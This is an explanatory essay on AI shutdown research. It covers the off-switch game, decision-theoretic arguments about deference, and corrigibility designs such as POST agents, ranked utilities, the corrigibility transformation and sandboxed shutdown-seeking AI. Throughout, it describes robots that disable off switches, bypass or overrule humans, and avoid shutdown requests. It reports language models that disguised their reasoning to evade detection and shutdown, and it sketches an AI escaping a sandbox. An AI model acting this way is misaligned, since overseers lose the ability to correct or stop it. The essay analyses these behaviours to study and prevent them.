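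The human also can't check what the robot claims to know. Suppose a crash would lose her 50 instead of 5, and the robot sometimes mistakes modern code for legacy code. If it always asks, its mistakes do no harm and the payoff is still 1. If it runs whatever it believes to be legacy code, the payoff is 7/4 − 12.5*e*, where *e* is the chance that it misreads modern code. Bypassing her is worse than asking if *e* is above 6%, but a robot that wrongly believes its *e* is 0 will bypass her anyway, like the wrongly certain hotel robot.

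Improving what the robot can tell the human is a good way to reduce the conflict between payoff and deference, because a human with all the robot's information can make every decision without lowering the payoff. Sharing that much may be impractical when the robot knows far more than she has time to read or can understand. A designer who still wants the robot to defer must then accept a lower payoff or give it something to value besides the payoff, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does in an adapted version of this game.

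## Does deference depend on how the robot makes decisions?

When the human's answer might be wrong or incomplete, deference depends on how the robot makes decisions. The robot in the off-switch game maximizes expected utility, and such an agent always has a reason to accept free information before it acts. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this theorem in 1967. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their result to the theorem, and Neth asks what happens to deference if the theorem doesn't apply to the robot.

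### Why free information never hurts

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B, that are equally likely to win. A winning bet gains $1 and a losing bet loses $2, so either bet is worth −$0.50 on average, and a sensible bettor declines both. Horse A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, and horse B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. If the bettor can hear an accurate weather forecast first, she can bet on the horse that suits the weather and expect to gain 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2 = $0.25.

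The general proof is short. Let *f* be the option that looks best now, and let *e* stand for each thing the agent might learn. The expected utility of *f* is an average over those possibilities:

E[*f*] = Σ P(*e*) × E[*f* | *e*].

After learning *e*, the agent can choose whichever option is then best, which is at least as good as *f* because *f* is still available. Replacing *f* with the best option in every term of the sum therefore cannot lower the total. The total rises unless one option is best whatever the agent learns, in which case the information makes no difference.

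The theorem is about what the agent can expect in advance. A bettor who follows the forecast will still back the losing horse a quarter of the time. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners of Good's theorem, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The proof makes several assumptions about the agent:

- It maximizes expected utility, using one definite probability for each possibility.
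- It is certain that it will *conditionalize*, meaning that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- Learning changes only its beliefs. Its options and its utilities stay the same.

The last assumption could fail for a robot that asks people what they want. Neth notes that the robot's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and that a robot might even have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He sets this problem aside to focus on the other two assumptions.

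### Robots that would rather not know

Some theories of rational choice let an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's version, *risk-weighted expected utility*, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements. If an option yields either a low or a high payoff, and the high one has probability *p*, its value is

low + *r*(*p*) × (high − low).

An ordinary expected utility maximizer has *r*(*p*) = *p*. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² is more cautious and values a coin toss between 10 and 0 at 2.5 instead of 5.

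*Is it Rational to Have Faith?*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Buchak's work, shows such an agent refusing free information. Anna is deciding whether to marry Bates, who is awaiting a verdict. Marrying him is worth 10 to her if he is innocent and 0 if he is guilty, and not marrying him is worth 1. Before the verdict, she is 90.3% sure that he is innocent. She expects an innocent verdict with probability 90%, which would raise her confidence to 99%. A guilty verdict would lower it to 12%.

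Suppose Anna uses *r*(*p*) = *p*². If she says yes now, the marriage is worth 0.903² × 10 = 8.15 to her. A guilty verdict would lower this to 0.12² × 10 = 0.144, which is less than 1, so she would refuse him. If she waits, she therefore has an 89.1% chance of 10, a 10% chance of 1 and a 0.9% chance of 0. The value of this is 0.991² × 1 + 0.891² × 9 = 8.13, so she does slightly better by not waiting for the verdict. (The handout leaves the figure for deciding now unweighted, at 9.03, which makes waiting look much worse than it is.)

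An expected utility maximizer with the same beliefs would marry Bates whatever the verdict, because the marriage would be worth 1.2 to her even if he were found guilty, so she would lose nothing by waiting. Anna's problem is that she can foresee a verdict changing her mind, perhaps wrongly. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, argues that faith involves ending the search for evidence, and that whether this is rational depends partly on how conclusive any contrary evidence would be.

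Such an agent may avoid even a completely true report. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) describes a lottery with a hundred tickets. One option pays $1,000 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. If an agent has *r*(*p*) = *p*² and values money in proportion to its amount, it values the second option at about $990, so it takes the certain $1,000.

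If she learned that her ticket was one of the first eleven, she would switch to the second option, which would then be worth about $1,653 to her. If it wasn't, both options would pay $1,000. Finding out would therefore have the same result as taking the second option, so she prefers not to find out. The report would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her whether she held ticket 1.

Neth next considers an agent with *imprecise* probabilities, which uses a range when the evidence doesn't support a single number. Suppose a robot gives exactly even odds that a hotel is worth 3 or −1 to Alice, so booking it is worth 1 on average. Her friend Bob offers an opinion, but the robot has no idea how often Bob is right. If Bob says that Alice will like the hotel, the chance that she will is the chance that Bob is right, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The range is the same if he says she won't.

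If the robot judges each option by the worst probability it can't rule out, it will value the booking at −1 after hearing Bob, and so do nothing. It therefore expects 0 if it listens and 1 if it doesn't. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, treat this kind of case as a conflict between two compelling views: that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs, and that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence.

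Neth's remaining case is a robot that maximizes expected utility but doubts that it will update correctly. Exact conditionalization is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. An advanced robot would also know that it is a physical system whose updating could break down. Even a robot that always conditionalizes may not be certain that it will. Neth argues that any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

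A referee suggested that if these ways of deciding are dangerous, people could avoid building robots that use them. Neth thinks this would be a significant loss, because many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want their machines to take them into account. This reply works only for the cases of risk and ambiguity, since nobody chooses to build a robot that updates badly.

### A flawless human makes the decision rule matter less

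None of this gives a robot a reason to bypass a flawless human whose decision it has to follow. Whatever the hotel is worth, deferring to her is at least as good as booking it or switching off. A cautious robot, or one with imprecise probabilities, can recognize this as easily as an expected utility maximizer can. So can a robot that doubts its own updating, because the human's decision takes effect without the robot having to update.

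Caution can even strengthen the case for deferring. When the robot believes the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, an ordinary robot gains 0.5 by asking a flawless Alice. A cautious robot with *r*(*p*) = *p*² values booking at about 23.3 and deferring at 24.3, so it gains almost 1. Its gain is larger because Alice's veto removes the worst outcomes, which matter most to this robot. It keeps asking her until her error rate reaches about 2%, compared with about 1.2% for the ordinary robot.

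The result is different if the robot can hear Alice's answer and then decide for itself what to do. Suppose Alice always answers correctly, but the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that it will take whatever she says to mean the opposite.

| What the robot does about the hotel | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Books without asking | 40 |
| Asks, then decides for itself | 38.45 |
| Asks, and has to follow the answer | 40.5 |

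This robot has a reason to ask the human only if it can't overrule her answer. Neth's objection about learning therefore holds only if the human is fallible or poorly informed, or if the robot is free to ignore her and doesn't trust itself to interpret what she says.

The table also shows why Good's theorem doesn't establish that robots will defer. The theorem applies to an agent that keeps all its options after learning something, but a robot that defers can no longer book if Alice refuses. This makes no difference in the original game, because a robot that trusts Alice completely would do what she says anyway. It matters once her answers can mislead, as in the earlier example of a 2% error rate.

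Neth points out that designers face a problem either way. If the robot has to carry out Alice's decision, it may avoid asking because she might mislead it. If it can decide for itself after hearing her, it may avoid asking because it doesn't value the information, or it may ask and then ignore her. Similarly, an expected utility maximizer in Anna's position would lose nothing by hearing the verdict, but having to obey it would lower her expected utility from 9.03 to 9.01.

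One way out is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute Anna could decide to marry Bates whatever the verdict, and would then have no reason to avoid hearing it. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this a somewhat trivial way of rescuing the value of information. It would also be little help to Alice, since a robot that had resolved to book the hotel could listen to her and then book it whatever she said.

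### Neth's dilemma for provably beneficial AI

Neth concludes that any proof that AI will defer, or otherwise be beneficial, has to assume something about how the AI makes decisions and what it can know. With strong assumptions, such as expected utility maximization, certain conditionalization and perfect access to people's preferences, researchers can prove interesting guarantees, but real systems may not meet them. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but support weaker guarantees. Neth allows that some assumptions might be both strong enough to be useful and weak enough to be realistic, but doubts that anyone can identify them while so little is known about future AI.

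Of the three strong assumptions, only perfect access to the human's preferences is essential to the off-switch game, and it is also the least realistic. If the robot has to follow a flawless human's decision, deferring is safe for it even without the other two. Neth's argument about misleading answers is therefore more damaging than his argument about unusual decision theories.

He also grants, for the sake of argument, that it makes sense to describe AI systems as following decision rules. Nothing in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. This limits how far both the theorems and the counterexamples apply to existing systems.

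### Designs that don't depend on uncertainty about what people want

Some researchers have tried to give robots a reason to accept shutdown that remains even when the robots become certain of what people want. Utility indifference, which compensates a robot for what it loses by stopping, was an early attempt. Later designs change what the robot values, which outcomes it compares, or what it is rewarded for.

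**Ranked utilities.** In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University gives the robot five scores, ranked by importance. They reward deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and doing the task. The robot maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that lower scores can't outweigh a higher one. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 and the weights are 300, 200, 100, 40 and 1, a robot that acts without asking loses 600 on the first score and can gain at most 260 from truthfulness, keeping options open and the task combined. It therefore defers even if it is certain that its plan is good.

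Nayebi's robot doesn't need to be unsure of its owner's preferences, but its designers have to define the five scores and train the robot to estimate them accurately. With the weights above, if the estimated total is never wrong by more than 0.1 and the robot plans perfectly, Nayebi's theorem limits the chance of a safety failure in a single decision to 2.4%. But an error of 0.01 in the score for deferring becomes an error of 3 in the total, which raises the limit to 72%. The robot also defers to poor judges, so the toddler could stop the self-driving car. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops any action she can expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

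The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes building agents with "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a whole course of events, and a shutdown makes it shorter. Suppose a robot brings one cup of coffee if someone switches it off early and ten if it runs all day. Tampering with the switch would take the time needed to bring one cup, but would cut the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%. An ordinary robot tampers, because that raises the average from 5.5 cups to 8.1. A POST agent compares only days of the same length. Tampering loses it a cup whether the day is short or long, and it doesn't count the better chance of a long day as a gain.

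This design assumes that training can produce an agent with no preference about how long it runs, and that its owner can accept the consequences. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, such an agent averages about 50, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be richer if they don't pay. Because the agent doesn't care how long it runs, it also has no reason to give up a cup of coffee to mend a loose wire in its off switch.

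**The corrigibility transformation.** Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) modifies almost any goal by changing when the robot is rewarded and what for. The robot can refuse shutdowns and other changes without penalty. For each possible action, it predicts how well its original goal would go if it refused. It receives that prediction as an immediate reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts changes. In the coffee problem, with a bonus of 0.05, the rewards are as follows.

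| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coffee, refuse shutdown | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch the coffee, accept shutdown | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Disable the switch first, refuse shutdown | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the switch first, accept shutdown | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The robot does best by going straight for the coffee and stopping if someone asks. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept a change, whether or not one comes, so it has no reason to provoke a shutdown.

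Hudson's method doesn't require the robot to care about human preferences, which he considers an advantage over the off-switch game. It does require accurate predictions and a robot that cares only about its immediate reward. Disabling the switch must also reduce that reward at least slightly, or the robot would do just as well by disabling it. The original goal can't place value on its own survival. Hudson relies on that goal to keep people well informed and to ensure that a shutdown does no damage. He reports that the method worked in grid worlds, and that adding a version of it to language models' prompts greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

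**Shutdown as the main goal.** A robot that wants to be off is normally useless or manipulative, as Hadfield-Menell's random-switch model showed. Following earlier proposals by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson and others, Conitzer considers making use of that desire. The AI's main goal is to shut itself down, but its makers confine it to a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment, and put the shutdown button just outside. While it can't reach the button, it pursues a second goal, such as answering questions. The makers design the sandbox so that any dangerous ability also lets the AI reach the button. An AI that gained free access to the web could shut itself down at once by visiting a particular page. One that became good at manipulating people could shut itself down by solving puzzles about what people are thinking, which would have to be easier than manipulating its operators.

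For this arrangement to work, the makers must foresee every dangerous ability and provide an exit that is easier to use than the ability is to abuse, but nobody has to notice the danger and decide to press a switch. The AI also has to shut down quickly and quietly, without destroying anything or building other machines to make sure it stays off. Conitzer worries that people might simply restart the AI in a stronger sandbox, which would defeat the purpose of the safeguard, and that they might come to depend on a system that one day finds the button.

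*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford, leaves the original AI unchanged and adds a layer that decides when to consult a person. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". Her choice to oversee takes effect only if the AI asks. In the version they tested, both sides share a reward that penalizes questions, oversight and unsafe actions. The AI and the human can also have different rewards. Overman and Bayati prove that if these rewards have a suitable common part and the human gains nothing extra from being asked more often, then any single switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can't harm her.

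The shared reward requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe, and the two sides have to coordinate. In their grid-world experiment, an unsafe action loses 50 points, while asking and overseeing lose 0.1 each. If the AI's next action has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and oversight always prevents the danger, the expected results for that step are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
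| AI plays | −5 | −5.1 |
| AI asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The best result by far comes when the AI asks and the human oversees. But if the AI is playing and the human is trusting, neither can improve the result by changing only their own choice. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever safety is achievable, there is a safe arrangement with as little oversight as possible, but a shared reward doesn't by itself prevent the pair from settling into playing and trusting.

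In the experiment, both sides started by intervening about half the time. They found a safe arrangement in which unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero and the intervention rate fell to 28%. The simulated human could recognize lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and chose a safe direction at random. A second experiment used 144 tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. A language model played the human there as well, so neither result shows how real people would behave.

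### A less demanding version of the problem

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that researchers have asked for more than safety requires. Thornley's version of the problem calls for an agent that shuts down whenever someone presses the button, never tries to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad thinks a narrower requirement is enough to address arguments that AI could destroy humanity. When its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, the agent must shut down on request and not try to prevent requests. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

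Thorstad applies this to Thornley's 2024 theorem. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the button in itself. He proves that if the agent prefers the outcome it expects without a press, it will reliably try to prevent a press. Thorstad replies that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to shut down.

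A request can change an agent's preference by giving it information. Suppose a robot's plan is worth 10 if it goes well and −500 if it ends in disaster, and the robot estimates a 1% chance of disaster. The plan is worth 4.9 on average, so the robot prefers it to being off. If an urgent request to stop raises the robot's estimate to 10%, the plan is worth −41 on average, and the robot prefers to be off. Thorstad notes that this is how the off-switch game works. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would also have a direct reason to comply.

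Thorstad concludes that defenders of Thornley's argument would have to show that an agent could be confused about human preferences, or indifferent to them, even after an emphatic warning. He considers failing to do everything people want a much smaller fault, and compares it to his dog, which disobeys him but which he is confident won't eat him. But his reply works only if the robot thinks a disaster is possible and treats the request as evidence of one. Carey's robot with the wrong sign fails the first condition, and a robot confident enough in its plan to dismiss the request as a mistake fails the second.

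The dog also shows a problem with requiring the robot not to prevent requests. A dog that drops its food on command can learn to eat where its owner can't see it. A robot that merely obeys requests may likewise have a reason to avoid receiving them. The robot has no such reason if it values a request as information and meets the conditions of Good's theorem, including the freedom to decide for itself afterwards. So Thorstad's answer brings back the assumptions that Neth questions.

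Thorstad's practical concern is the *safety tax*, the performance that developers give up to make a system safer. His example is a POST-agent, which has no preference for longer runs and so may miss a large benefit that takes time to achieve. That loss may be too great if catastrophic resistance to shutdown is less likely than researchers fear. The argument is weaker against Hudson's design, which is meant to preserve performance. The narrower requirement applies only when the agent's actions would in fact be catastrophic, and a robot mistaken about its own plan may not recognize such a case. A designer might therefore want it to obey ordinary shutdown requests as well.

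## What did the formal model reveal that the slogan hid, and what did the model hide in turn?

Almost every result so far has come from changing one assumption about the robot, the human or the switch, and asking whether the robot would still defer. Daniel Dennett recommended much the same test for thought experiments long before the off-switch game existed.

### Turning the knobs on the coffee story

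In *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman, 1996), Dennett says of intuition pumps that "they're not arguments, they're stories". He first used the term against Searle, but he came to think that such stories are philosophy's real legacy. His examples include Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon, which he calls memorable, vivid and technically full of holes.

The test came from Douglas Hofstadter, who put together *The Mind's I* with Dennett in 1981. He advised treating a thought experiment as a device with many settings and turning all the knobs. For Searle's Chinese room, they varied the system's material, size, speed and accuracy, and what sort of being sits inside. If a reader's judgment changes with details that shouldn't matter, those details are probably producing the judgment.

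The coffee story has knobs too.

| Detail | New setting | Does the robot still have a reason to avoid a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| The errand | Buying milk, playing chess or calculating pi | Yes |
| The word "dead" | The robot's battery is flat | Yes, so it should recharge first |
| The timing | The shutdown comes after the coffee | No, if there is only one errand |
| The goal | Getting itself switched off, as Conitzer proposes | No |
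| The robot's knowledge | It isn't sure its owner still wants coffee | Unclear |
| The person at the switch | The owner has just noticed that the coffee is scalding | Unclear |

The reasoning is the same if the robot has a flat battery instead of being "dead", but nobody is alarmed by a robot that charges itself before going out. Much of the story's force as a warning comes from the word "dead" and the thought of a struggle over the switch.

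Intuition doesn't settle the "unclear" cases. Some readers will expect a doubtful robot to stop and ask, while others will expect it to carry on. The off-switch game settles the question, but we would miss the answer if we varied only one factor. Suppose the robot is either sure that coffee is worth 1 or thinks it equally likely to be worth 3 or −1. The owner either presses the switch 10% of the time at random or presses it exactly when the coffee would be bad for her. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is as follows.

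| | Owner presses at random | Owner presses when the coffee would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is sure | −0.1 | 0 |
| Robot is unsure | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The main thing the formal model revealed is that the robot has a reason to defer only if it has doubts and its owner is well informed. The slogan leaves out both the robot's certainty and the owner's reasons, so readers had no cue to change them together. Clark's summary of the game ten years later still included both conditions.

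Dennett thought intuition pumps were mostly for persuading and teaching, and seldom for discovery. Williams and Barwich (2025) argue in *Science as Intuition Pump* that he underestimated them, because a pump that draws on science can change how people apply a concept and so help them make discoveries. The coffee story supports a modest version of this claim. It made the incentive to avoid shutdown obvious, and its gaps gave Hadfield-Menell's group something to look for, but the group needed a calculation to make the discovery.

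### Why a false model can still be a good argument

The game is plainly untrue of any real robot and owner, but the philosopher Timothy Williamson doesn't think that is a reason to discard a model. In *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (2018), he points out that a standard model of foxes and rabbits treats the number of rabbits as continuous, so it passes through 199.5 on the way from 200 to 199. The model still correctly predicts that the two populations will rise and fall out of step. Williamson says most models are "born refuted" by the usual standards of philosophy, where one counterexample is enough to refute a claim.

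His example of a model at work in philosophy is a lottery with 100,000 tickets. Suppose you accept any statement that is at least 95% likely. You then accept that the winning number is at least 5,001 and that it is at most 95,000. But you can't accept that both are true, because the chance of that is only 90%. If the lottery can have any number of tickets, the same problem arises for every threshold except 0% and 100%. The organizers of a real lottery may miscount or lie, but adding those details would only delay the result.

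A model is useful because people can change one part, calculate what follows, and sometimes find that their instincts were wrong. Williamson adds that only a better model displaces an old one. The new model should handle the counterexamples and also reproduce the old model's successes.

The toddler in the self-driving car is a counterexample to the idea that robots should defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added a parameter for human error instead of dropping the idea. Garber and colleagues later extended the model to robots that know things the human doesn't. Their version includes the original game as a special case, where its main result still holds.

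Williamson also describes models of things that don't exist. Biologists who wonder why no animal needs three sexes to reproduce can't observe such an animal, so they model one and see what goes wrong. The Berkeley group was in a similar position in 2016, because there was no machine they could observe that was both able to guard its off switch and unsure of its goal.

It is harder to say how much such a model can establish. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, divide very simple models into two groups. A model of the sun and one planet is *embedded* in Newton's mechanics, a well-confirmed theory that physicists can use to add the missing planets. A model with no such theory behind it is *autonomous*. Their main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people of two colors on a grid move whenever fewer than about 30% of their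 neighbors share their color. Segregated districts appear even though nobody wants them. Reutlinger and his co-authors argue that this explains how segregation could arise without strong prejudice, but doesn't establish how it arose in Chicago.

By this test the off-switch game is autonomous. It uses the mathematics of game theory, but game theory is not a confirmed account of how trained machines behave. So the game shows how a machine that single-mindedly pursues a goal *could* have a reason to leave its switch alone. This possible exception refutes the claim that every such machine must resist being switched off, but it isn't enough to support the broader statement by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs", because that depends on what people can build.

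*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* raises a fair question about models like the off-switch game, which leave out factors known to matter and often can't be made realistic step by step. The mathematical part of the game doesn't rely on credibility, because Theorem 1 is proved. But the model offers only a plausible story that a developer could produce the robot it describes.

### Where the assumptions sit

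Some of the game's assumptions are adjustable numbers, such as σ for the robot's uncertainty and β for the human's error. The 2016 paper includes plots of Δ for a range of both. Wängberg and colleagues considered the bell curve and the error formula behind those plots typically unrealistic.

Other assumptions are part of the model's structure and can't be changed by adjusting a number. One is that asking doesn't reduce the human's payoff. This assumption is implicit in the payoff table, where the human gets *U*<sub>a</sub> both when the robot acts at once and when it asks and she agrees, so a researcher has to write a different table to question it. Garber and colleagues stated the assumption explicitly but kept it in their own game.

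The game does not represent the remaining assumptions, which connect it to real systems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the robot's goal is "by design" to do what is best for the human. They thereby assume that the whole problem of building such a robot has been solved.

The table lists the main assumptions, with the year in which someone published a challenge or tried an alternative.

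| Assumption | Where it sits | Who questioned it, and when | Did the 2016 authors raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is unsure of *U*<sub>a</sub> | Number: σ | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Yes, and studied it |
| The human judges perfectly | Number: β | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | Yes, and studied it |
| Beliefs follow a bell curve, and errors follow one formula | Shape of the belief and of π | Wängberg and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, as simplifications |
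| The robot's prior is correct | Structure: its belief matches the true distribution | Milli and colleagues, 2017; Carey, 2017 | Yes, as future work |
| There is only one decision | Structure: the order of moves | Milli and colleagues, 2017; Freedman and Gleave, 2022; *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, 2025 | Yes, as future work |
| The robot has nowhere else to learn about *U*<sub>a</sub> | Structure: the human's decision is its only evidence | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016; Freedman and Gleave, 2022 | Yes, as an important limitation |
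| Only one person matters | Structure: one human payoff | Hadfield-Menell and others, by 2021 | Yes, in a list of omissions |
| Asking is free | Structure: matching payoffs | Freedman and Gleave, 2022; *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, 2025 | No |
| The human knows all that the robot knows | Structure: she knows *U*<sub>a</sub> | Garber and colleagues, 2024 | In part |
| The human can rank every pair of options | Structure: a single utility function | *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, 2025; Benavoli and colleagues, 2025 | They called a utility function a key assumption |
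| The robot maximizes expected utility and updates correctly | Structure: the definition of Δ | Neth, 2025 | No |
| Observers can tell a person's wishes from her mistakes | Link to the world: the choice of π | Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017 | Only that human decisions are hard to model |
| Real systems behave like ideal decision-makers | Link to the world | Hadfield-Menell, speaking to Filan, 2021; Neth, 2025 | No |
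| Developers can make a system aim at the human's payoff | Link to the world: "by design" | Yudkowsky, 2022 | No |

"The Off-Switch Game" deserves credit for raising many of its own limitations. It named two topics for future work, wrong models and repeated decisions, and critics and members of the same research group took up both within about a year. The 2017 work on repeated decisions concerned orders in general, though, and work on repeated shutdown decisions came only in 2022. The paper did not list the downside of asking the human, which Freedman and Gleave examined six years later.

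The question of who knows what took eight years to address, although "The Off-Switch Game" came close in its footnote about a human who knows something the robot doesn't. The paper does not cover the case where the robot has the vital fact.

The game also hides a danger by assuming a single human. It counts only her payoff, so a robot that faithfully serves a tyrant gets a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that better ways of making machines do what one person wants could produce very bad results where power is concentrated, and that alignment research is about as open to misuse as a technology could be. By then he had worked on games in which a machine learns from several people.

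The formal model's links to the world are the hardest to test, because behavior alone rarely reveals what a system is aiming at. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a small language model that had to choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper treats KEEP as resembling self-preservation within the test, but not as evidence of a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. The same caution applies to STOP, because a language model could choose it without any doubt about its goal or any interest in what the human knows.

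### The case against formalizing

One objection is that formulas suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Suppose three robots each have beliefs about *U*<sub>a</sub> with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the human makes no mistakes.

| Robot's belief about *U*<sub>a</sub> | Δ |
|---|---|
| Equally likely to be 0 or 2 | 0 |
| A bell curve | 0.08 |
| 80% likely to be 1.5, 20% likely to be −1 | 0.20 |

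Anyone who plotted only the bell curve would report an incentive of 0.08 and might not notice that this figure depends on the choice of curve. The human's β is a bigger problem, because it is a single number for something that varies with how tired, rushed or well-informed she is.

This objection applies much more to the sizes of the quantities in the game than to their signs. Theorem 1 holds for beliefs of any shape, so the robot never has a reason to avoid asking a perfectly rational human. Readers can sensibly rely on results like this and treat figures such as 0.08 as illustrations.

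A more serious complaint is that mathematics draws attention to whatever is easy to calculate. Dennett complained in the 1990s that philosophy had become dry and "sometimes ridiculously technical", and thought there was less room for applied mathematics than many people supposed. In the off-switch literature, researchers varied β and σ right away, while the burden of asking a question had no symbol and went unexamined for years. The dates only partly support the complaint, because the robot's prior had no adjustable parameter either, yet Carey challenged it within a year.

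Because the game is about when deferring is worthwhile, it also narrows attention to robots that work out whether to defer. Filan called this calculated deference and said it made him nervous, since a robot that is wrong about what he wants could reason its way into an irreversible mistake. He hoped for a robot that would stop even when it thought stopping was a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that such obedience is better when the designers may have missed something important, and calculation is better when they have done a good job. Designers have to judge which case they are in, and the game does not model that judgment.

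Filan asked whether the paper had convinced the sceptics, who were part of its intended audience, and Hadfield-Menell answered, "Not really." He thought that they had moved on to other concerns, and that papers like his had helped make AI risk a less taboo subject. Russell's slogan has probably done more than the mathematics to persuade strangers.

Most of what the critics found missing from the game was also missing from the slogan. In the coffee story, asking a question has no downside, and nobody knows anything that the robot doesn't. But the game, unlike the slogan, has exact definitions, so Garber and colleagues could find the one to change, keep everything else, and calculate the result. They then listed the assumptions they had kept: that asking has no downside, that there is only one decision, and that the human is rational.

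The model also helps with questions that are hard to answer from memory or instinct. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell tried to recall whether it is better for a designer to overestimate or underestimate people's error, but couldn't, and said he would have to look again. Neither mistake is always safer, and Theorem 2 can be used to calculate the loss from each in a particular case. In the earlier example, with a β of 1 and a mean of 1, the robot with a standard deviation of 3 should ask and the one with a standard deviation of 1 should not. A designer who overestimates error by setting β at 5 stops the first robot from asking, which loses 0.60. A designer who underestimates it by setting β at 0 makes the second robot ask, which loses about 0.13.

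Hadfield-Menell had a similar surprise in later work on *inverse reward design*, which concerns robots whose designers had only some environments in mind when they wrote the reward function. Suppose the designers planned for paths and grass, and the robot encounters lava. The robot considers several reward functions the designers might have meant, and chooses the route whose worst score under those functions is highest. His first attempt at this cautious planning failed completely, and it took him a long time to see why.

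Suppose the robot compares options by their worst score across two candidate functions. One scores the path at 2 and the lava at 3, and the other scores the path at 2 and the lava at −10. The worst scores are 2 for the path and −10 for the lava, so the robot keeps to the path. Adding 20 to both of the second function's scores still leaves it preferring the path by the same margin, but the worst scores become 2 for the path and 3 for the lava, so the robot walks into the lava. People's observed behavior can't determine these constants, and Hadfield-Menell's program was setting them arbitrarily. His remedy was to pick one outcome that every candidate must score equally. That choice turned out to determine what the robot does when it is unsure, which a verbal instruction to "be careful when in doubt" would never have revealed.

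Adding every missing feature to one model would not solve the problem of hidden assumptions. Reutlinger and his co-authors mention a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, based on real records. It is far more realistic than Schelling's grid, but probably no researcher could understand how it works. Off-switch researchers have mostly built many small games that each change one or two things, which is a better approach. Hadfield-Menell sees a use for both simple and elaborate versions, and values the original because people can explain it to friends with no technical background.

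### Steps for another informal argument

The same procedure works on arguments unrelated to robots, such as the claim that a mechanic who both diagnoses and repairs cars has a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs.

1. **Write down the premises, including any that seem too obvious to state.** In the coffee argument, the neglected premise was that the robot already knows what its errand is worth. The claim about the mechanic assumes that only today's bill matters.
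2. **Build the simplest version that gives the informal conclusion.** Hadfield-Menell began with a switch pressed by chance, which showed precisely what was missing. Suppose customers accept 90% of recommendations at random and a repair earns 100. A needless recommendation is worth 90, so the mechanic always makes one.
3. **Turn chance events into people who have reasons.** Hadfield-Menell replaced the random press with a human who knows whether the plan is good. Suppose 20% of customers get a second opinion, and being caught loses the mechanic 600 in future business. The needless recommendation is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40.
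4. **Include the behavior you fear and the easy way out.** The robot can bypass the human, and it can also switch itself off, which exposes designs that are safe only because they are useless. The mechanic must be able to lie, and also to turn cars away.
5. **Choose what counts as zero, and say why.** The game gives being off a value of 0. This is harmless for a robot that goes by averages, but as the lava example shows, it can decide everything for one that goes by worst cases. For the mechanic, zero could be an honest diagnosis with no repair.
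6. **Put a number on what people dispute, then try the extremes and a case you already understand.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let β run from perfect judgment to a coin toss, and checked the result against the toddler. The mechanic's model should give the right answer for a customer who is a mechanic too.
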